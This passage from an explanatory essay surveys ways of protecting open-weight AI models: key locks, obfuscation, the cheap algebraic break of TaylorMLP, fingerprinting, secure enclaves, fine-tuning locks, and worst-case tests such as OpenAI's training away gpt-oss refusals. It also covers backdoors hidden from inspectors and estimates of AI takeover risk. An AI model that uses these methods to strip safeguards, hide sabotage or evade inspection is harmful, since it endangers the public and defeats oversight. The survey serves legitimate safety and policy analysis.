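In one test, the private data was a set of 400 invented biographies. The keyed model recalled all of them and the public model recalled none. El Feghali and colleagues then fine-tuned the public model on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half, much like the held-out-facts test for unlearning. It scored zero even after 100 passes through the data. By contrast, a few good examples are usually enough to unlock a password-locked model. With only part of the key, accuracy stayed near zero until the researchers applied more than 90% of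 the correct swaps.

These results are better than those of most unlearning methods, but the models had at most 650 million weights, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof. They tried three kinds of attack but not a systematic search for the swaps, which seems the obvious next step. Someone who had half of the biographies could look for swaps that make those biographies more probable, and the right swaps would reveal the other half too. A simple check of the weights' sizes also identified the movable ones with moderate accuracy, but it did not show how to rearrange them.

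A leaked key may be the more serious danger. The key for the larger model is about 13 kilobytes, compared with 11 megabytes for a conventional add-on of similar ability. Its small size makes it easy to send to a trusted laboratory and just as easy for someone there to pass on. The developer cannot change the lock on copies people have already downloaded, so one leaked key opens all of them.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, avoid the problem by not releasing the weights. They give users different levels of access to a single model by switching off parts of its weight matrices. They acknowledge that this does not survive changes to the weights, so users may only send requests to a hosted copy.

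### Scrambling the whole program

A developer might escape the dilemma by putting the key in the file but making it impossible to find. The published program would refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. The developer would scramble the whole program so thoroughly that nobody could separate the refusal from the knowledge. Computer scientists call this technique program obfuscation.

An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into a "virtual black box", which does the same job as the original but reveals nothing beyond what people could learn by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

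The idea of the proof is to build a program that gives itself away. Suppose a program contains a long random password, a long random reply and a secret. It does two things:

- If the input is the password, it gives the reply.
- If the input is another program, it runs that program on the password. If the result is the correct reply, it reveals the secret.

Someone who can only send inputs to the program will never learn the secret, because they would have to guess the password or write a program that gives the correct reply to it. But someone who has the scrambled code can run the program with its own code as the input. However thoroughly it is scrambled, that code does the same job as the original, so it gives the correct reply to the password and the program outputs the secret.

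The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but it does not show that any particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. A developer would need a different guarantee, and cryptographers have found a weaker one called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, credit Jain, Lin and Sahai with showing in 2021 that such obfuscators exist under natural cryptographic assumptions.

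This guarantee could be useful if a refusing model gives exactly the same outputs as some ignorant model of the same size, one that never learned the dangerous subject. Nobody could then tell the scrambled versions of the two models apart. Any practical method of extracting a dangerous fact from the first would also have to work on the second, which is impossible if the second doesn't contain the fact. The developer wouldn't need to find the ignorant model, as long as one exists.

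But the guarantee applies only if the refusing model and the ignorant one give the same output for every possible input. A single strange prompt that makes the refusing model reveal something the ignorant one lacks is enough to break this condition. Real models are a long way from meeting it.

### What scrambling would cost

Indistinguishability obfuscation works on circuits made of simple logic gates. Kalavasis and colleagues describe how to convert a neural network into such a circuit, scramble it and convert it back. If each weight needs about 1,000 gates, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would become roughly 3 × 10^15 gates before scrambling.

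The only theoretical guarantee is that the work grows as some power of the number of gates. If that power were two, scrambling the model would take about 10^31 steps, or hundreds of thousands of years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second. This estimate is crude, but it shows why a method that counts as efficient in theory can be useless for a language model.

Homomorphic encryption, a related technique, lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It typically makes a computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, according to *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to distribute models without losing control over their use. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between about three hours and 12 days.

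Homomorphic encryption also leaves the answer encrypted, so the holder has to ask the developer to decrypt it. The developer regains much of the control it would have over a hosted model, but the holder can no longer use the model independently, which was a main reason for downloading it.

### Why misleading prompts would still work

Even a perfect obfuscator that added no computing overhead would preserve the model's mistakes. A scrambled program has to give the same outputs as the original, so if disguising a harmful request as fiction gets the original model to answer, it will also work on the scrambled one.

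Scrambling would block the attacks that have worked best against open-weight models. The holder could no longer fine-tune the refusals away or edit out a refusal direction. If the developer scrambled the whole process of writing a reply, the holder also could not supply the reply's first words. The holder could still try the attack available to any customer of a hosted model, and no provider would be watching.

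The lack of supervision matters because nobody limits the number of attempts. Suppose that one misleading prompt in 10,000 works. A customer whose provider closes the account after 20 attempts has a 0.2% chance of success, while someone who tries 50,000 prompts on a private copy has a 99% chance. The program cannot keep count of failed attempts, because the holder can always restart it from a fresh copy. The developer also cannot fix a weakness that somebody discovers later.

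Locking the knowledge cryptographically would remove most of what makes open weights valuable. A safety researcher could not study the activations, and a hospital could not fine-tune the model on its own records. The main remaining benefit would be that people could use the model in private.

### TaylorMLP and the 22-cent attack

Since strong obfuscation isn't feasible, some researchers have tried less computationally demanding ways of disguising weights. Cheng and colleagues explain that adding a check that runs the model only if the user has permission fails, because anyone who has the file can find the check and delete it. A practical scheme therefore has to build the protection into the model's calculations.

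*Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposed a scheme called TaylorMLP. In one component of each layer, a model computes something like

output = *W* × *f*(*z* + *b*)

where *z* is the input, *W* and *b* are weights, and *f* is a fixed curve. TaylorMLP replaces this formula with a Taylor series, a sum that closely approximates it near a chosen point *z*₀:

output ≈ *T*₀ + *T*₁(*z* − *z*₀) + *T*₂(*z* − *z*₀)² + …

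The developer publishes *z*₀ and the *T*s instead of *W* and *b*. *Taylor Unswift* reports that the model kept its accuracy but generated text four to eight times more slowly, a deliberate slowdown to discourage large-scale unauthorised use. The paper also describes recovering the weights as infeasible.

In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered them with little more than school algebra. Each *T* after the first is *W* multiplied by a known function of *z*₀ + *b*, so dividing one by another cancels *W*. For example, if the curve is *f*(*t*) = *t*³ and *s* stands for *z*₀ + *b*, then *T*₁ = 3*Ws*² and *T*₂ = 3*Ws*. If the file gives *T*₁ = 150 and *T*₂ = 30, dividing the first by the second gives *s* = 5, so *W* = 2. The curves in real models are more complicated, but a computer can solve the equations numerically.

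In six models with up to 13 billion weights, the attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. The slowest case took under ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a GPU, and the computer time would have cost 22 cents to rent.

*Taylor Unswift* tested whether people could rebuild the weights by training on data, but not whether they could solve for them directly. Yang and colleagues recommend that designers of future schemes state exactly what each scheme protects, prove it from accepted assumptions and test the scheme against serious attacks before release. They add that a developer who has already published a model in a broken format cannot easily switch to another. Even if TaylorMLP had not been broken, it would have protected a company's ownership better than it protected the public, because the disguised model gives the same answers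 as the original.

### Detecting misuse afterwards

Cheng and colleagues want models that anyone can run but that work properly only with the owner's permission for each request. They prove that indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough to build one. They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers, because the answers themselves can train a copy. In their analysis, the number of answers that is enough for a good copy grows with

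1 ÷ (permitted error)²

so halving the error takes about four times as many. For dangerous knowledge, this means that trusted users could leak a subject through the model's answers without ever breaking the lock.

OML 1.0, the version that was built, has the more modest aim of catching unauthorized use. The owner fine-tunes the model to give particular replies to secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that offer the model to the public agree to report each use and put down a deposit. Inspectors then send them the secret questions. A company loses its deposit if its model gives the trained reply and the company has no record of permission.

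If a company fails to report a fraction *α* of its requests, the chance that it escapes *n* such tests is

(1 − *α*)^*n*

If 5% of uses go unreported, the chance that 100 tests all miss them is about 0.6%. The researchers could add around 1,000 fingerprints to a model with about 7 billion weights with little loss of accuracy, and many of the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning.

OML 1.0 lets holders inspect and modify the model. But it deters only companies that have a deposit to lose and that inspectors can reach with their secret questions, so it does not deter someone who runs the model at home to learn about pathogens.

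### Secure hardware

Special chips offer another way around the key dilemma. Some processors contain an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer would publish encrypted weights. The enclave would check that the user has permission, then decrypt the weights and run the model internally.

Cheng and colleagues rate enclaves as much stronger than software disguises and say they require much less computation than homomorphic encryption. In 2024 they considered enclaves unsuitable for models with billions of weights because they were ready for use only on ordinary processors, not on commercial GPUs. That objection may no longer hold. As a compromise, they suggest protecting a small but essential part of the model in an enclave and disguising the rest.

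Users and developers would have to trust that the chip's manufacturer made no mistakes and that nobody can infer the contents from side effects such as timing or power use. That trust is hard to justify when the attacker owns the machine and can take it apart. If one person extracts the decrypted weights, they could publish them for everybody else to download. A model that runs only on approved chips, and that nobody can inspect or fine-tune, is also closer to a hosted model on the user's premises than to an open-weight one.

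### Locks against fine-tuning

Other locks leave the weights readable and only try to make them hard to change. *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking* (Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues, 2026) applied SpecDef, the defence that increases curvature, to the genome model Evo 1 to try to stop people from using fine-tuning to restore what filtering viral data had removed.

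The lock worked against attackers who did not know about it. With the strong version of the lock, ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse than before at predicting whether a virus causes disease and which hosts it infects. But an attacker who knew about the lock could split the protected layers, as Rosati and colleagues' theorem implies, and recover some of the ability to predict disease by using more computation.

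Karatzikos and two of the same colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat weight locking. Their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), lists this among the current gaps in developers' safeguards. Locks matter more for models that read only genetic sequences than for chatbots, because these models don't converse and so can't refuse a request.

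In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) explain why such a lock is hard to build. A simple rearrangement of the weights is easy to undo, and a developer who uses training to find weights that resist training faces the same difficulty as the attacker. In a small test on handwritten digits, they tried 29 settings at three learning rates. None produced weights that were both hard to train and faithful to the original, although such weights exist.

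Their own method, developed at Apple, uses a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a computer training the model needs them again later to work out how to adjust the weights. The researchers therefore replaced one large component in each layer with a chain of more than 140 thin ones, which had about as many weights in total and were trained to give nearly the same outputs. The new model runs only somewhat slower but takes far more computing resources to train.

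On a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, fine-tuning the locked version to a given quality took at least 6.4 times as much computation as fine-tuning the unlocked version, and the locked version never became as good as the unlocked one could. The lock also lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%. An attacker can convert the chains back into ordinary components, but this takes roughly as much work as making the lock. That is an obstacle for one person with one task, but a group could do the conversion once and share the result.

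A factor of 6.4 is useful but small by the standards of cryptography. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing the filter on their largest protein model would cost $47 to $79, and the lock would raise that to about $300 to $500. It also makes harmless fine-tuning more expensive by a similar factor. The lock is unlikely to protect refusals, because a holder can edit out a refusal direction without any training. It would work better with data filtering, where the holder has to teach the model something new by training it.

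### Hiding things from inspectors

Methods that could hide dangerous knowledge from someone who has the model file could also hide dangerous behaviour from an inspector. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a consultancy to build a loan-approval model. The consultancy plants a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an applicant's stated salary or address guarantees approval, and then charges applicants to use it.

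Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor, and the bank could not find it by inspecting the weights if the consultancy obfuscates its models before delivery, supposedly to protect its trade secrets. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that nobody could feasibly distinguish the backdoored model from an honest obfuscated one, given standard cryptographic assumptions and the existence of indistinguishability obfuscation. Someone who had seen several of the altered applications could not work out how to make another.

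That result depends on a kind of obfuscation that is still impractical for large models, but the backdoor that Draguns and colleagues built and tested does not need it. They conclude that their backdoor casts fundamental doubt on attempts to detect hidden behaviour before a model goes into use. If locked sections became normal in open-weight models, an inspector who found one could not tell whether it held virology for licensed laboratories or an instruction to sabotage its users. A government could require developers to hand over their keys, but only for the sections that its inspectors had noticed.

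## What this means for deciding whether to release weights

A developer can reasonably judge a hosted model by how it behaves with its safeguards on. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a test of 52 models on biology prompts that a public model should decline, and the results spanned more than 90 percentage points. These results help compare hosted models, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals for a few dollars. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to judge the most dangerous model that a capable person could make from the weights.

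### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. The attacker is still far stronger than the one Tamirisa and colleagues considered, who was limited to 500 steps of fine-tuning.

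They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web while it worked and gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, its weakest area.

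One of the tests consisted of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After the training, the model scored higher than the experts, though it still did worse than them at debugging protocols.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on an in-house test of practical biology know-how and lower on the other three in-house biology tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models were about equal on average.

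The altered model was generally a little better at biology than the leading open-weight models of the time. In SecureBio's tests, it was three to five points ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web access. Before the alteration and without web access, another open-weight model usually scored about as well as gpt-oss.

Training for cyberattacks achieved very little. After training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, the model still scored below o3 on every test. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web searches helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

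These results supported release in two ways. The altered model performed roughly at or below the level of a model that OpenAI considered acceptable, and it added little to the capabilities people could already download. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, which would probably have raised their scores. That strengthens the second argument, because gpt-oss would then have added even less.

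### What a worst-case test can miss

Testers who succeed in making a model dangerous prove that it can be done, but a failure shows only that their own attack didn't work. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further pre-training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can try larger training sets, better tools, and further pre-training years after release.

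Attackers also get better help over time. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents are gradually removing the need for expertise, leaving cost as the main obstacle to an attack. The case GovAI described, in which a non-expert undid a biological model's filter in a weekend, fits this argument.

Better search tools could make a released model more dangerous even if its weights never change. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find technical answers on the web more easily than novices do, so a model that has learned a subject may also be better at searching for information on it than one that hasn't. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

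The comparison with existing models has a different weakness, which is that small increases add up. Suppose each new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the best one before it. Each release looks like a small step, but capability doubles after 15 of them (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1). Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as having High capability in biology. Open-weight models have since caught up with the hosted models of that time, at least in general ability. A developer today could truthfully say that a new model adds little to what is already available and still release a model well above the level that reassured OpenAI in 2025.

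### RAND's tests of newer models

RAND, a US research organisation, tested several open-weight models in a 2026 study led by Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who runs RAND's work on AI and biotechnology. Guerra's team found the models' capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. Guerra named no models and gave no scores when describing the study, so its results are hard to compare with OpenAI's. The finding about safeguards is easy to believe, since Hossain and colleagues broke all 21 models they attacked.

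Few developers test for this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation methods suited to open weights and looked for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards they checked, and most met none.

### Releasing only below a threshold

One response is to set a capability threshold above which developers do not publish weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out such a scheme. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They argue that developers should assess what someone with ample resources could extract from the weights, and set the threshold lower than for a hosted model.

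The limit on dangerous capability should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Suppose 2% of attempts to misuse a hosted model would succeed without safeguards, and its provider blocks nine attempts in ten. Only 0.2% then succeed. An open-weight model has no provider to block attempts, so it does as much harm if its success rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the hosted model's rate without safeguards.

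The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because even a maliciously altered copy would pose an acceptable risk. In the red zone, the developer suspends release. The yellow zone between them is harder to handle, because providers of hosted models manage such risks by checking customers' identities and filtering requests, and neither measure works once the weights are published. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend limited or gradual access for models in the yellow zone. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group of hosted users. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

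Under the framework, developers make an overall judgement rather than apply a formula, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. That judgement includes how well a society could withstand the harm, through measures such as cybersecurity and DNA screening. This is sensible in principle, but published weights can be downloaded anywhere, so a threshold that suits a well-prepared country may be too high for one without DNA screening.

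Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided whether to release the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company removed the models' refusals and tested the resulting versions, and it hired four outside organisations to test Inkling. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It considered this comparison necessary but not sufficient, and also asked whether the models' ease of use would make harmful abilities available to more people.

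### Waiting for defences to improve

Thinking Machines also makes the best case for delay. It argues that a release's safety depends partly on the defences around it, so a model that is too risky to publish today may become safe enough later. The company proposes widening access in stages until then. It might start with a few defenders using a hosted copy, let vetted groups fine-tune that copy on the company's servers, and give selected researchers access to the weights. The public would get monitored access before the weights were released for anyone to download.

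Defenders learn by using capable models, but widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Widening it in stages eases this problem because the provider can still monitor users and revoke access. Thinking Machines admits it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

A delay is also worth less if somebody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. With open-weight models only about three months behind, a company that holds its weights back for a year may do so while similar weights are available for most of that time. Thinking Machines relied on this kind of comparison with other available models when it released Inkling. Waiting helps most when the model would be the most capable one available for download, or when several developers wait together.

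Defenders get a head start in any case, because capable models usually appear in hosted form first. Epoch AI estimated this head start at six to seven months for cybersecurity. A software company can repair many flaws in that time, but no country could develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

### Counting lives on both sides

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a 2025 forum post, estimates the harm from releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author expects their release to cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic, but still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms.

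The estimate of deaths is rough. The author estimates that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. For that average to reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or the pandemics would have to be deadlier.

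However, the author thinks open weights reduce the risk that much more powerful AI systems escape human control, because outside researchers can study and alter the models and the public becomes more aware of what AI can do. The author estimates the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Counting only lives, a year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced those expected deaths by one part in 16,000. For someone who thinks the larger danger is 100 times smaller, the reduction would have to be one part in 160, which is much harder to believe.

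A reader of the post objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models and had worked mostly with models of 8 or 32 billion weights. Most of the tampering experiments described earlier also used small models. If this remains true, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which learn less about dangerous subjects. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

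The author does not campaign for release, and would consider it harmful if it did not benefit later safety. The author also thinks open weights would probably become harmful despite that benefit under some conditions, such as when models make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Models have come much closer to these conditions since 2025, so the post supports releasing the best models less strongly now than it did then.

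### The companies' letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter and that the Trump administration had considered action against open models. CBS News counted more than 70 companies behind the letter. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

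The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, and that many independent researchers will find problems a single company would miss. They also point out that closed models are not automatically safe, since attackers can steal them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If everyone depends on a few closed models, one failure can affect many people.

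The break-in at Hugging Face supports the first of these arguments, because closed models refused to help the company investigate. But the letter's argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, not biology. Many signatories also have a commercial interest, since they sell chips, computing or services to people who run open models.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

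Amodei disagreed most with the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. Biology has no equivalent of the software repair that a company can send to millions of computers overnight. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, but that doesn't make the point about timing wrong.

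The two sides are closer than they seem, since both favour rigorous testing and Anthropic leaves open whether an open-weight model could pass. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive. The signatories want restrictions tied to demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants testing before release to determine whether a model should be restricted. Waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule for a model that might help start a pandemic, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

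### Barriers outside the model

Guerra describes getting information from a model as "one small step". An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The trial described earlier gives this view some support, since access to language models did not help novices complete laboratory work. Newer models might help more.

How reassuring this is depends on how many of the steps a model can help with. Suppose there are five steps, counting information as the first, and an attacker has a 10% chance at each. The chance of completing all five is

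0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. A model that supplies all the information but nothing else raises the first factor to 1 and makes success 10 times as likely. A model that merely doubles the chance at every step makes it 32 times as likely. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows why a test of factual knowledge alone could miss most of the danger.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue for testing whether models can guide users through all the key elements of success. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra judged in August 2026 that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed.

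The same multiplication also helps the defender. A barrier outside the model that halves the chance of success at any one step halves the chance of the whole attack succeeding, and no change to the model's weights can remove it. The best-known example is DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. According to estimates in the 2025 forum post, much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs, while filtering or unlearning would reduce it perhaps two- or threefold.

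Screening has limits too. A state can avoid it by making its own DNA. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra's list of the main dangers of AI in biology includes help with evading such controls, help with making known weapons, and the design of new ones. The forum post's author expects screening to be less effective once models can assist advanced weapons research.

RAND (2026) recommends nine measures that work together. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one extends the screening of materials and customers. Three more aim to deter attacks by providing early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two are monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone attacker, but a government with a weapons programme is more likely to be deterred by the risk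 of getting caught.

Open weights weaken part of this plan, since nobody can monitor a model running on a private computer. Screening materials therefore matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. RAND warns that some measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the US acts alone, so a developer who publishes a highly capable model now is relying partly on barriers that do not exist yet.

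### What governments ask of developers

No major government has a general ban on publishing the weights of capable models. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of those models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the regulation of open weights, concludes that existing rules are poorly suited to models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards people can remove by fine-tuning.

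In the US, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Those 30 days matter more for open weights than for a hosted model, because open weights can't be withdrawn if officials find a problem after release. Forkast noted that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights a week before the framework's August 1 deadline. As a Chinese company, Moonshot would have had little reason to take part anyway.

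Chinese guidance puts more weight on cooperation. According to Tse and colleagues, the national standards committee TC260 recommends that developers work with open-source communities to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. A list of prohibited uses may influence companies, but it will not stop someone who has the weights and intends to violate it.
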